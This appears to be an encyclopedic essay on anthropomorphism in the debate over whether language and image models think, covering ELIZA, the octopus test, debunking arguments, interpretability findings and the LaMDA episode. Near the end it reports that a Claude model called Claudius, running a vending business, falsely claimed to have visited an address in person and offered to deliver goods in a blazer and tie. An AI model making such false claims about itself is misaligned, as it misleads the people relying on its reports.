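# Anthropomorphism in the debate over whether language and image models think

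## What does it mean to anthropomorphize a language or image model?

Anthropomorphism is the attribution of human traits, especially mental ones, to something that is not human. People have done it with gods, weather, pets and cars. They now do it with language models, which produce text and run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and with image models, which produce pictures from written descriptions called prompts. Philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers disagree about whether these systems think, reason or understand. The word "anthropomorphism" comes up constantly in that debate, mostly as a complaint that anyone who believes a chatbot thinks has attributed a human trait to a machine that lacks it.

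People criticized anthropomorphism long before computers existed. *Making Sense by Making Sentient* (Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues, 2010) credits the Greek thinker Xenophanes with naming the tendency in the sixth century BCE. Xenophanes had noticed that people's gods looked like their worshippers, and joked that cows would worship gods shaped like cows.

### What the word covers

The word has at least three uses, and arguments about AI go wrong when people switch between them without noticing.

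Psychologists mostly use "anthropomorphism" to mean a tendency, which Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007) define in *On seeing human* as reading human traits, motives or feelings into the real or imagined behavior of nonhuman agents. Under this definition, the attribution can be true. Someone who credits a chimpanzee with a plan is anthropomorphizing in this sense, and may well be right.

Anthropomorphism can also mean a way of speaking. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, give the example "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France", where "says" presents ChatGPT as a speaker who intends something. A person can say this without believing it has intentions, just as an office worker can say that the printer doesn't want to print without believing that printers have desires. The philosopher Daniel Dennett turned such talk into a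 deliberate method, the "intentional stance", which means predicting what a system will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. But Freire and colleagues point out that experts also slip into this way of speaking, and so take for granted the understanding that is in dispute.

As a criticism, "anthropomorphism" means the error of attributing a human trait without good grounds. A critic who uses the word this way has to show that the grounds are lacking. A person's tendency to see minds in things, or fondness for mental verbs, is not enough to show this. Freire and colleagues say that psychological attributions to AI need not always be mistaken.

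Engineers add to the confusion by calling a machine "anthropomorphic" when they mean that it looks or sounds human. Phillips and de Visser (2026), in *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, want to separate humanlikeness from anthropomorphism. A robot's painted eyes are a feature of the robot, while the belief that it is looking at someone is an observer's inference, which the designer may not share. The same distinction applies to a chatbot's first-person voice and a user's belief that somebody is speaking.

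### Why people do it

Even simple moving shapes can lead people to anthropomorphize. For *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) made a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a section that opens like a door. They asked 34 undergraduate women to write down what happened. One described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms, though even she once wrote "he" for the large triangle. The other 33 described the actions of living beings, mostly people and in two cases birds, and 19 told a connected story. In the most common kind of story, a man fights a rival over a girl, who escapes with the rival. Heider and Simmel told another 36 participants to treat the movements as human actions, so their answers are weaker evidence of a spontaneous habit, but they agreed closely, with 35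 describing the large triangle as aggressive, a bully or something similar.

Heider and Simmel did not test whether the women who watched the film believed the shapes had minds. They never asked the women whether a triangle could really be angry, and they wrote that the correctness of the responses was not their concern. They also used words like "fight" and "chases" in their own summary of the film, because a purely geometrical description would have been too hard to follow. The women's descriptions could therefore reflect a belief, a convenient way of speaking, or some of each.

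How much people anthropomorphize varies by person and occasion, and Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo try to explain this variation with three factors. The first is "elicited agent knowledge". People know more about human minds than about any other kind, and they use that knowledge when something unfamiliar behaves a little like a person. A chatbot that answers in fluent first-person sentences is a very strong trigger, since until recently only people produced such sentences at length. Freire and colleagues call the effect "linguistic pareidolia", by analogy with seeing faces in clouds.

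Another factor is the wish to understand, predict and control one's surroundings, or "effectance motivation". A user whose chatbot refuses a request it fulfilled the day before may decide that it is in a mood, because that would explain the change. Waytz and colleagues found something similar with ordinary computers. Among 49 students, those whose computers malfunctioned more often were also more inclined to say that the computer seemed to have a mind of its own (a correlation of 0.52). In a follow-up experiment, 32 people rated 30 gadgets, including an alarm clock that runs away from its owner, after being told to answer literally. Gadgets described as unpredictable averaged 2.02 on a seven-point scale of humanlike mental traits, against 1.69 for those described as predictable. Both averages are close to "not at all", so the participants attributed little mind to either group. In brain scans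 of another 23 volunteers, the researchers found activity similar to what appears when people consider other people's minds. They took this as a sign that the mental talk was more than metaphor, though it is evidence only about how the volunteers thought, not about whether the gadgets had minds.

The remaining factor is the desire for company, or "sociality motivation". Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games. In the chatbot group, the more people wanted support, company or someone to talk to at the outset, the more human qualities they later attributed to Replika (a correlation of 0.40). Loneliness at the outset made no difference (0.03), so the desire for company may matter more than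 a lack of it. This doesn't fit well with the 2007 theory's prediction that people anthropomorphize more when they lack social connection. The result is hard to apply to the debate about thinking because the study's scale averages ratings of agency, experience, consciousness and general human likeness. A high score could come from a user who believed that Replika had feelings but had no view on whether it could reason.

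### ELIZA

The best-known case of anthropomorphism toward a computer program dates from the 1960s, when Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote a program that could hold a typed conversation. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) explains how it worked. The program scanned the user's sentence for a keyword, split the sentence according to a template, and put the pieces back together around a stock phrase. For example, one template matched "you" and "me" in "It seems that you hate me", kept the word between them, and produced "What makes you think I hate you". It would have repeated any other words between "you" and "me" in the same way. If the program found no keyword, it printed an all-purpose remark or went back to something from earlier in the conversation.

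Weizenbaum's main script for ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist who reflects the patient's words back. He chose the role because a therapist can get away with seeming to know nothing. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist answers "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the request has a purpose. He wrote that the background knowledge, insight and reasoning users found in ELIZA were "the speaker's contribution to the conversation".

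Weizenbaum was unsettled by how readily people made that contribution. The Eliza Archaeology project's *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024), a post by David Berry, gathers his accounts of the most famous incident. His secretary had watched him work on the program for months and knew it was a machine. One day she asked to try it, typed a few sentences, and asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum later wrote that brief exposure to a simple program "could induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". Readers of his story now call the habit of reading too much understanding into a program's output the ELIZA effect.

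"Delusional" is a strong word for what Weizenbaum saw. A person may want privacy while writing in a diary without supposing that the diary understands, and nobody recorded what the secretary believed. Berry has not been able to identify her, and notes that later writers tend to confuse her with the unnamed "young lady" whose conversation Weizenbaum published. It is safer to conclude that people can know what a program is and still respond to it socially. In *The Embodied Hijack*, Macrine (2026) thinks the same is true of today's chatbots, and that people who accept that a chatbot has no inner life still apologize to it or soften a refusal. She hypothesizes that they respond this way before considering what they are talking to, because throughout human evolution only living bodies produced fluent, responsive communication.

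Weizenbaum expected people to stop attributing understanding to a program once its workings were explained, at which point, he wrote, "its magic crumbles away". He was right about ELIZA, because no one would call filling in templates and repeating stock phrases understanding. Whether explaining a language model would have the same effect depends on whether its workings include anything people would call understanding.

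### How the models work

A language model is a neural network, a very large arrangement of simple arithmetic units whose connections have adjustable strengths, or weights. To produce text, the software cuts the input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These numbers pass through many layers of the network. At each layer, a mechanism called attention updates the numbers for each token with information from other tokens, in proportion to their relevance. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", the numbers for "it" pick up information about "class". The network then gives a probability for every token that could come next. For example, "be" gets a high probability after "To be or not to". The software picks a token, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text, repeating this hundreds of times to produce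 a page of prose.

A language model gets its weights from training, not from a programmer setting them by hand. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes two stages. In pretraining, the network predicts the next token in an enormous body of text and code, often trillions of words, and an algorithm keeps adjusting the weights to reduce the errors. This produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but cannot reliably hold a conversation. Given a question, it may well continue with five more questions, as though the text were an exam paper. Posttraining then adjusts the weights further, first on examples of prompts with good responses and then using people's rankings of different responses, until the model answers like a helpful assistant. Many current models also produce intermediate text, called a reasoning trace, before the answer.

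The "I" in a chatbot's replies comes from this second stage, though perhaps not entirely. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, since its training text is full of them, and that posttraining draws out and refines one, the Assistant. On this account, a user who chats with Claude is dealing with something like a character in a story that the model generates. Developers shape the character on purpose. Starting with Claude 3, Anthropic, Claude's developer, added "character training" meant to instil traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness. But Anthropic also maintains that human-like behaviour "appears to be the default", and that it would not know how to train an assistant without it. If so, some of the likeness that prompts users to anthropomorphize came from the human writing in the training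 text, not from a design decision.

Saying that a language model "predicts the next token" settles less about whether it thinks than Weizenbaum's explanation of ELIZA did. ELIZA's templates were its whole method, whereas predicting the next token is the task a language model was trained on, which leaves open how the trained network does it well. Millière and Buckner call it a "redescription fallacy" to conclude from the training task that a model only predicts and therefore cannot reason. They think someone has to examine the trained model to find out whether it can.

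Most image models have no assistant character, and a common kind, the diffusion model, works differently from a language model. In training, the software adds random noise to a captioned picture, has the network estimate the noise, and adjusts the network's weights slightly when the estimate is off. After training on a great many pictures, the network can clean up a noisy image so that it comes closer to matching a given caption. To make a new picture, the software turns the prompt into lists of numbers and starts from pure noise. The network uses those numbers to estimate the noise, the software removes some of it, and the two steps repeat, often a few dozen times. Other image models build up a picture piece by piece, much as a language model builds a sentence. In some chatbots, a language model also rewrites the user's prompt before the image model receives it, so a user who complains that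 "it misunderstood me" may be talking about two systems.

### Three senses of "think"

People who argue over whether any of this amounts to thinking often have different things in mind.

To think can mean to behave as a thinker would. Alan Turing moved the discussion toward this sense in 1950, when he replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a test of whether a machine could pass for a human in a typed conversation. He wanted something people could check and, as Freire and colleagues note, did not present passing the test as a definition of thought.

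To think can also mean to work out an answer through a suitable internal process. Philosophers use a 1981 thought experiment by Ned Block to separate this from behaviour. Block imagined a machine, since nicknamed Blockhead, that holds an intelligent conversation by looking up each input in a database of every possible exchange. Blockhead behaves like a thinker but works nothing out. Millière and Buckner explain why language models are not literally Blockheads. The models memorize some of their training text, but their capacity to memorize is limited, and they produce text that appears nowhere in it. This leaves open what process they use and whether it deserves to be called reasoning. People also disagree about how closely a suitable process would have to resemble a human one.

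Thinking can also mean conscious experience, where having a thought feels like something to the one who has it. Psychologists who study how people perceive minds similarly distinguish agency, which includes planning and self-control, from experience, which includes pain and pleasure. Someone can attribute agency to a system without attributing experience to it. The dispute over whether models reason and understand is about behaviour and process, and a person can take either side while holding that no machine feels anything.

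People can easily slide from one sense to another in the middle of a sentence. Macrine writes that people talk as if AI systems "know, decide, want, or understand", despite knowing that such systems have "no inner life". Her sentence moves from knowing and understanding, which a system might achieve through a suitable process, to inner life, which most readers will take to mean experience. A model's lack of experience would show that it understands nothing only if understanding requires experience, which needs a separate argument. Elsewhere in the article, Macrine grants language models "high intelligence" but denies that they generate goals. People who believe that models think slide in the opposite direction. For example, a user watches a chatbot solve a hard problem, concludes that it reasons, and begins to worry that it might be lonely.

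People use anthropomorphism both to dismiss and to defend the claim that models think. Deflationists hold that terms such as "believes" and "reasons" are not literally true of current models. Many of them describe a language model as a "stochastic parrot", a 2021 label for a system that strings words together by probability without reference to meaning, and attribute any impression that it does more to the human habit of seeing minds everywhere. Inflationists hold that at least some mental terms are literally true of the models. Some treat the models' likeness to humans as evidence, reasoning that a system that writes, argues and draws so much like people probably shares some of what enables people to do these things. Others accuse deflationists of anthropocentric bias, which means judging a machine by human standards in a way that hides its abilities.

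## Does the charge of anthropomorphism refute the claim that models think?

Most deflationists support the charge of anthropomorphism with an account of what language models do. The charge is only as good as that account, and several writers have given different versions of it.

### The deflationist case

McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, criticized fellow AI researchers for giving parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND" and "GOAL", which he called "wishful mnemonics". A researcher who calls a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what he needs to show, and McDermott thought such a researcher was most likely to mislead himself. He advised calling the loop "G0034" instead and seeing whether anyone still believed that it did some understanding. The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell has since revived his phrase for a fallacy in current thinking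 about AI, as *wishful mnemonics* (2023) recounts. The same test could be applied to today's "reasoning models" and to the intermediate text that their developers label "thinking".

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), make the stronger claim that a system that learns only from text cannot learn what the text means. They define meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker uses it to communicate, and understanding as working out what the speaker is communicating from the expression. Someone who hears "Open the window!" has to connect the words with a window and the speaker's wish to have it opened. They argue that a system that learns only from text has no access to windows or wishes, so it cannot learn to connect words with them, however much text it sees.

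Their best-known argument is a thought experiment called the octopus test. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen anything on the islands, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict how B will answer A. One day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. Small talk goes smoothly, since the replies only have to sound right. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks. The octopus has no idea what a coconut or a rope is, so it replies "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did after similar-sounding messages, and A is satisfied. Finally, a bear chases A, who has only a few sticks and begs for advice on making a weapon, and the octopus can't give any useful advice.

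Anthropomorphism first appears in the catapult part of the story. A finds the reply meaningful because people who write English normally mean something by it, so she supplies the meaning herself. Bender and Koller also gave a version of the bear problem to GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. One of its answers was to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store.

A year later, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors published the paper that introduced the label "stochastic parrot". Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, quote its claim that a language model produces text without intending to communicate and without representing the world or what the reader is thinking. On this view, the reader's own grasp of language creates the illusion that the text means something. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*,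 points out that this was one part of a broad critique that also covered the size of the models, the origins of their training data and the harms of synthetic text. People later used the phrase on its own as a general theory of what language models are.

The AI researcher Murray Shanahan argues that someone who types "The first person to walk on the Moon was" is, strictly, asking which words are likely to come next, given the statistics of an enormous body of human writing, though the question seems to be about the Moon landing. "Neil Armstrong" is a good answer, just as "little star" is a good answer to "Twinkle, twinkle". But knowing that some words tend to follow others is not the same as knowing the fact they express, and a model can contain facts without believing them, as an encyclopedia does.

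Shanahan still does not object to "the model knows" as shorthand, and he allows that talk of belief becomes more apt when the model is part of a larger system that can look things up or act in the world. He also finds reasoning harder to rule out than belief. Anyone can infer from "all squirgles are splonky" and "Gilfred is a squirgle" that Gilfred is splonky, without knowing what a squirgle is, so a lack of contact with the world would not stop a model from reasoning. But he worries that a model may produce valid arguments only by mimicking those in its training text and its prompt. He would want someone to find a mechanism inside the model that follows the logic of the problem before he fully trusted its reasoning.

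### The charge as an argument

People who accuse others of anthropomorphizing seldom spell the accusation out. Here is one way to do it:

1. People believe that a language model reasons because its text reads like a person's.
2. The text would read like a person's whether or not the model reasoned, because the model learned from text that people wrote.
3. People tend to see a mind behind such text whether or not there is one, as some of ELIZA's users did.
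4. So the causes of the belief would produce it whether or not it were true.
5. A belief with causes like that is unjustified, unless there is other evidence for it.
6. So, without other evidence, the belief that the model reasons is unjustified.

Philosophers call this a debunking argument, and it is a reasonable reply to many confident claims about chatbots. But people often add a seventh step, "so the model does not reason", which does not follow. Inferring that a belief is false from where it came from is the genetic fallacy. Suppose someone reads the time from a stopped clock that shows ten past three. The clock would show ten past three at any hour, so it gives no reason to believe either that it is ten past three or that it isn't. Similarly, a program part called "UNDERSTAND" may or may not understand anything, and renaming it "G0034" removes only the support that the name seemed to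 give.

The argument also applies to fewer people than its users tend to assume. It applies to those who believe that a model thinks because its text sounds human. A researcher may instead cite the model's solutions to problems unlike any in its training text, or what its internal computations look like, and step 5 makes an exception for such evidence. Step 2 is also more plausible for some text than for other text. Learning from human writing is enough to explain why a chatbot says "Great question!", but it explains much less fully how a model correctly solves a hard problem that nobody had written about.

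The same argument can be made against deflationists. Some people may deny that machines think because they want thinking to be unique to humans, and they would want this whether or not machines thought. That would be a poor reason for the denial, but pointing it out would not show that machines think.

### An invented example

Some made-up numbers show how much a debunking argument weakens the case that a system reasons. Suppose someone who has not yet seen a system's output puts the chance that it reasons at 30%. Of 1,000 such systems, 300 would reason and 700 would not.

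At first this person assumes that human-like text is strong evidence of reasoning. A system that reasons has a 0.9 chance of producing it, and a system that doesn't has a 0.01 chance. Then 270 of the 300 reasoning systems write like people, and so do 7 of the other 700. Of those 277 systems, 270 reason, so on seeing human-like text this person should raise their estimate from 30% to about 97%.

A deflationist now points out that a system trained on human text has a 0.9 chance of producing human-like text whether or not it reasons. Human-like text then comes from 270 reasoning systems and 630 others, and 270 out of 900 is 30%. The debunking argument removes the whole increase from 30% to 97%, but it does not reduce the belief to zero. The belief would fall below 30% only if human-like text were *less* likely from a system that reasons than from one that doesn't, which deflationists do not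 usually claim.

Next, the person gives the system problems of a new kind. Suppose that, among systems that write this well, those that reason have a 0.6 chance of solving the problems and the others have a 0.1 chance. Of the 900 systems, 162 that reason and 63 others succeed, so success raises the person's belief that the system reasons to 72%. Failure would lower it to 16%, because 108 systems that reason and 567 others fail.

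In each case, the ratio between the two chances determines how much the evidence counts. Human-like text was 90 times as likely from a reasoning system as from one that doesn't reason under the naive assumption, but equally likely from either after the debunking. Success on new problems was 6 times as likely from a reasoning system. The conclusion also depends on the starting probability, so two people can agree about every piece of evidence and still disagree about the model. Someone who began at 1% would reach only about 6% after the same success.

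Grzankowski and colleagues argue that people should attribute a mind to something that seems to have one until they find a good reason not to. They borrow a comparison from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who imagined a pen pal of many years. Nobody would need to meet the pen pal to conclude that he had a mind, and Harnad thought it would be arbitrary to deny a mind to a machine that wrote the same letters just because it was a machine. Unlike a human pen pal, however, a language model learned to write by doing something very close to predicting the next token in trillions of words of other people's writing. This difference weakens the comparison and is already a reason to put less weight on how the model's letters sound. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that such considerations can override this default, and they examine two ways in which deflationists have tried to override it.

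### Arguments from failure

If a student does well on her tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on other teachers' tests, the tutor will start to doubt that the student understands arithmetic. Grzankowski and colleagues use this comparison to introduce what they call the "robustness strategy". A model that has an ability should succeed at any type of task for which that ability is enough. If it fails at one such task, the ability is no longer the best explanation of its successes, and people should be less confident that the model has it. This is more than debunking, because the failure is evidence against the ability, like the failure that lowered the belief to 16%.

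*Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes Tomer Ullman's well-known variation on a psychological test. Psychologists have long used stories about mistaken characters to test whether children can keep track of what other people believe. In one story, a bag full of popcorn is labelled "chocolate", and a character who has seen only the label will expect chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent. In many such examples GPT-3.5, a model from the early days of ChatGPT, passed the original test but failed to take into account that the character in the new version could see the popcorn. Ullman concluded that these models probably cannot represent other minds.

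Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a failure counts against an ability only if nothing else explains the failure equally well. For example, language models have often miscounted the r's in "strawberry". A model receives the word as a few tokens, perhaps "str", "aw" and "berry", and has no direct access to the letters, so the mistake is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. A system that reasons would be just as likely to make this mistake as one that doesn't, so the mistake shouldn't change how likely we think it is that the model reasons. The errors about the transparent bag may be similar. Keller and Eisenmann report that in a later study many of these errors went away once the story explained what people can see through a transparent bag, so the models may have been able to keep track of beliefs but not known enough about transparent bags.

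People also fail in odd ways at things they can do. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer "two", although they know that the Ark was Noah's. Grzankowski and colleagues see a parallel in how models handle an old riddle, in which a boy's father dies in a car crash and the surgeon at the hospital says "I can't operate – that boy is my son!" The traditional solution is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Models still gave this answer when the riddle was changed so that the mother died in the crash. In both cases a familiar question seems to have set off a familiar answer before anything checked the details. One commentator took the models' answers as proof that AI was still at the stage of "pure regurgitation", but nobody concludes from the Moses question that people can't reason. Grzankowski and colleagues acknowledge that the parallel is only suggestive and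 that people may be less vulnerable to the surgeon riddle than models are. The parallel shows that a system can make this kind of mistake and still be able to reason, but not that the models' mistakes have the same cause as people's.

Another difficulty is deciding how new a problem has to be. A model's success on a puzzle it saw in training proves little, and changing the characters' names hardly makes the puzzle new. But nobody has a good rule for how much change is enough, and people too do better on problems that resemble ones they know. It is also unclear which features of a human ability a model needs to share. For example, people usually feel some discomfort when evidence contradicts their beliefs. If that discomfort is part of what a belief is, a model without it has no beliefs. But if making simple assertions or choosing between options is enough to have beliefs, chess computers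 have them too. Testing can't settle where to draw this line, and drawing it too close to the human case would be a form of anthropocentric bias.

These objections work best against an isolated failure. A deflationist can answer that the failures form a pattern. Suppose that, across many subjects, a model succeeds on problems close to its training text and fails as they get further away. One could explain each failure separately, citing tokens for one and transparent bags for another. But it is simpler to suppose that the model matches new problems to old ones by their surface features, and that hypothesis would also have predicted the failures. This reasoning seems methodologically sound, and even Grzankowski and colleagues grant that a bad enough pattern of errors would be strong evidence against an ability. But the pattern has to be found in the model under discussion. GPT-3.5's trouble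 with transparent bags is evidence about GPT-3.5, so a deflationist who wants to make the same claim about a newer model has to run the tests again.

### Arguments from causes

The other approach starts from how a model came to produce its text. Grzankowski and colleagues call it the "etiological strategy", after etiology, the study of causes, and divide it into two kinds of argument. In the first, a deflationist explains the text without mentioning any mental ability and concludes that the ability is unnecessary. In the second, the deflationist argues that the model's history or construction rules the ability out.

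Grzankowski and colleagues argue that the first kind works only if the non-mental explanation competes with the mental one, so that accepting one means rejecting the other, and is also the better of the two. Both conditions sometimes seem to hold, as when a chatbot writes that it is in pain. Its training text was full of people describing pain, which is enough to explain the output without real pain, and the chatbot might be playing a role.

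The same fact about training is much weaker evidence against the claim that a model reasons than against the claim that it feels. A system can copy a description of pain without feeling any. But if it solves a problem whose answer appears nowhere in its training text, it must have reached the answer some other way, and one possibility is that it worked the answer out. A writer who treats the two claims as one will therefore overestimate what the argument shows about reasoning.

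### "It only predicts the next word"

This is probably the most common argument from causes. It can be about the task developers trained the model on, or about what the model does when it runs.

As a remark about training, the claim that models only predict the next token invites the redescription fallacy that Millière and Buckner warn about, since there is more than one way to do that task. A model could correctly continue "4,817 × 392 =" with 1,888,264 by recalling that exact problem from its training text, by making an unlikely guess, or by calculating. Since no body of text contains every possible multiplication problem, a model that learned to calculate would predict the next tokens better than one that had only memorized. Similarly, Grzankowski and colleagues point out that completing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" means both predicting a word and finishing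 a piece of logic. Predicting text combines many tasks, some of which are reasoning tasks.

None of this shows that a model learns to do them by reasoning. Bender and Koller asked GPT-2 to continue "Three plus five equals", and its five attempts included seven, six, ten and five, but not eight. They argued that the problem was beyond any model that learns purely from text. Yet Keller and Eisenmann report that GPT-3, the next model in the series, could solve mathematical word problems like those in school exams. Developers trained both models to predict the next token, so no one could have worked out from that fact alone which of them could add. The same fact can hardly show that neither of them, nor any later model, can reason.

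Keller and Eisenmann compare training with evolution, whose "objectives" are as simple as staying alive and reproducing. Evolution still produced animals that defend territories and form friendships, because these behaviors help them survive and reproduce. The comparison shows that a simple objective can lead to complicated abilities. It does not show whether this has happened in a given model, and evolution had far more time and took place in a physical world.

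"It only predicts the next word" and "it's just matrix multiplication" are both roughly accurate as descriptions of what a model does when it runs. But a person's behavior can also be described in terms of neurons, and most people do not think that this description rules out thoughts. Grzankowski and colleagues therefore argue that deflationists must either accept that their reasoning would rule out human minds too, or explain why a low-level description rules out thinking in a machine but not in a person.

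A deflationist who takes the second option could argue that everyone has grounds for believing in human thought that do not depend on people's behavior, beginning with their own case. A complete account of the neurons would not remove those grounds. With a language model, behavior was the only evidence, so explaining how the model produces it leaves no further reason to believe that it thinks. This is a fair point about how much evidence there is, but it does not show that a system that works by matrix multiplication cannot reason. It also assumes that nobody has found anything of interest inside the model.

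Keller and Eisenmann describe a study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, names the capital of the state that Dallas is in. Researchers traced which patterns of internal activity led to which others, and found that the model first got from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. In related work, a model writing rhyming verse had candidate rhymes ready before it began the next line. Two linked steps of recall are a very modest kind of reasoning, and the method works for only some prompts and needs a lot of labelling by hand. Even so, these findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that a model which outputs one word at a time can't take an intermediate step or look beyond the next word. They are also a small example of what Shanahan asked for, a mechanism whose steps follow the structure of the problem.

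A similar difficulty faces Shanahan's claim that the mechanisms inside a bare language model cannot be sensitive to whether a sentence is true. Keller and Eisenmann describe an experiment on Llama-3-8B, a small model, in which researchers trained a simple classifier on recordings of the model's internal activity as it processed true and false statements. The classifier told the true statements from the false ones with 94% accuracy. So the model's internal activity does differ systematically with the truth of a sentence, at least for clear-cut statements. Keller and Eisenmann also say that the model itself determines whether a statement is true, but the experiment doesn't show this, because a classifier can pick up information that the model doesn't use. And Shanahan could still say that the model cannot check a sentence against the world, which was his main reason for denying that it has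 beliefs.

"It predicts the next word" is the simpler explanation because it adds no mental states, but Grzankowski and colleagues object that it explains too little. It fits whatever a model outputs, right or wrong, and so it predicts nothing in particular. The claim that a model can keep track of other people's beliefs implies success on other tasks that require the same ability, which researchers can check. A deflationist may predict that the model will fail when someone alters the story, but that prediction comes from the much more specific hypothesis that the model matches surface patterns. It doesn't follow from next-word prediction alone, since a model that reasons also predicts the next word. The pattern-matching hypothesis is a serious rival to the claim that models reason, and deflationists would do better to defend it than to say only that models predict the next word.

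Lin objects instead that the slogan describes a component, while people are usually arguing about a product. GeneGPT, a system that connects a language model to genetics databases, scored 0.83 on a set of genomics questions, while language models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. The model was still predicting tokens, but some of the tokens were now database queries. Access to tools matters a great deal for judging what a system can do, but less for judging whether it reasons, since anyone would score higher with a database to consult.

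### Does learning from text rule out understanding?

The octopus test belongs to the second kind of argument from causes, and it does not commit the genetic fallacy. Bender and Koller argue that a model lacks understanding because its training data lack what anyone would need to learn meaning. This reason does not depend on the fact that people are too quick to see understanding. If Bender and Koller are right, anthropomorphism explains why A, on her island, is fooled. Without their independent reason, there would be no reason to think she was fooled, so anthropomorphism would explain nothing.

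Grzankowski and colleagues say that anyone who argues this way has to show both that understanding requires a certain kind of history and that the model lacks it. On the second point, they suggest that a model may learn something about its readers' minds by getting better at predicting what people write. Posttraining may add to this, because it adjusts the model to human raters' preferences. They offer this only as a possibility, but it means that a deflationist can't treat it as obvious that the model lacks the required history.

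Bender and Koller limit their argument to systems that learn only from text. They accept that pictures could help a system learn meaning, as could data in which people have marked how one sentence relates to another. They think a model that had seen only programs, and never what the programs do, could not learn to run one. But they concede that public code includes tests stating what a program should output for a given input, and that a learner able to use those tests would have a partial link to what the code means. By this standard, many current models are no longer good examples of the octopus, because developers also train them on images and sometimes sound, and adjust them using people's judgments. It is debatable whether this is enough for understanding in Bender and Koller's sense, but their argument doesn't rule it out.

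The argument also has a gap where it deals with large amounts of text. Bender and Koller consider whether the octopus could keep up its impersonation if it had listened for long enough. They answer that people always have new things to say, so the octopus would have to memorize infinitely many replies. That would follow only if memorizing replies were the only alternative to understanding them. An octopus that had worked out from the messages how ropes, sticks and weights behave could give sensible advice about a catapult without ever having seen one. Current chatbots do give sensible answers to questions like A's, so the practical part of the prediction has not held up. Bender and Koller could reply that a good answer is still not understanding, since they define understanding by its connection to things outside language. They say much the same about translation. If a system that had learned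 only from text became an excellent translator, they write, one conclusion might be that excellent translation does not require understanding. This is consistent, but it means they are denying less than most readers will assume. An octopus that has never touched a rope may lack a full grasp of the word "rope" and still reason correctly about ropes, just as people can reason correctly about squirgles.

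### What deflationists can still say

A deflationist's best reply is that the debunking argument may not show that models don't reason, but it doesn't have to, because the burden of proof is on those who say they do. People don't normally believe that an object thinks unless they have a reason to, and if that reason turns out to be worthless, they should stop believing it. McDermott took this attitude to the researcher with the "UNDERSTAND" loop, who was guilty of begging the question "until proven innocent". This seems a sensible rule about what to assert, but it only supports the claim that nobody has shown that this model reasons, and a deflationist who makes that claim has to look at new evidence as it comes in. The stronger claim that the model can't reason needs evidence of its own.

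Grzankowski and colleagues defend what they call "modest inflationism". On one account of belief, to believe something is to have an internal state that represents it and plays the right part in causing behavior. If a language model has such states, they say, it is legitimate to credit it with beliefs, provided the word is clearly meant in this undemanding sense. A deflationist may object that this makes the claim true by weakening what "belief" means, and so question how much it establishes. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that such states are a real and basic kind of mental state, which people also have, along with much else.

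Lin draws a similar division but is more sceptical. He rejects the slogan about next-word prediction and credits current models with "functional understanding", roughly the ability to use information appropriately across different tasks. But he denies that they understand as humans do, because they have no bodies, do not keep learning from experience while in use, and lack a stable inner state.

It is less clear how far modest inflationism supports the claim that models *think*. Grzankowski and colleagues apply it to beliefs, desires and knowledge, but recommend more caution about mental states that seem to require a richly integrated mind. Their main example is consciousness, but they also list "rational deliberation". A reader could therefore accept all their arguments, agree that a chatbot believes that Paris is the capital of France, and still doubt that it ever thinks anything through.

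## Does a model's likeness to humans show that it thinks?

Inflationists often start from the ways models resemble people. A chatbot talks about itself as a person would, makes some of the mistakes people make, and manages without senses or abilities that some people also lack. People have used each likeness to argue that models think, with widely varying success.

### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

In 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, became convinced that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient. *LaMDA Comes Alive?* recounts that his team had been testing chatbots based on LaMDA for hate speech and other toxic output. He transcribed nine conversations and submitted an argument for the model's sentience. In one conversation, the chatbot's replies included a claim to be a person and a discussion of its rights. *Google's AI chatbot* (Prater, 2022) quotes Lemoine as saying that if he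 hadn't known what it was, he would have thought it was "a 7-year-old, 9-year-old kid that happens to know ...". Google put him on leave after he published transcripts, and later fired him. The company said it had found no evidence that LaMDA was sentient and a lot of evidence that it wasn't.

Sentience has more to do with feeling than with reasoning. But "inner thoughts" also come up in the transcripts, and many users make a smaller version of Lemoine's inference when they conclude from a chatbot's "I think" that it thinks. In *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, the philosopher Henry Shevlin (2026) gives two reasons not to take such statements at face value.

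One is the debunking argument, which works well here because a model trained on human writing would produce "I think" whether or not it thought. A friend who says she is tired, by contrast, learned the word through years of living among other people and sometimes being tired, so there is good reason to think her use of it depends on how she feels.

The other reason is that models also describe themselves in ways that are plainly false, so a model could report a thought it hasn't had. Anthropic once had a Claude model, nicknamed Claudius, run a vending-machine business in its offices. Claudius claimed to have visited an address in person and said it would deliver goods wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

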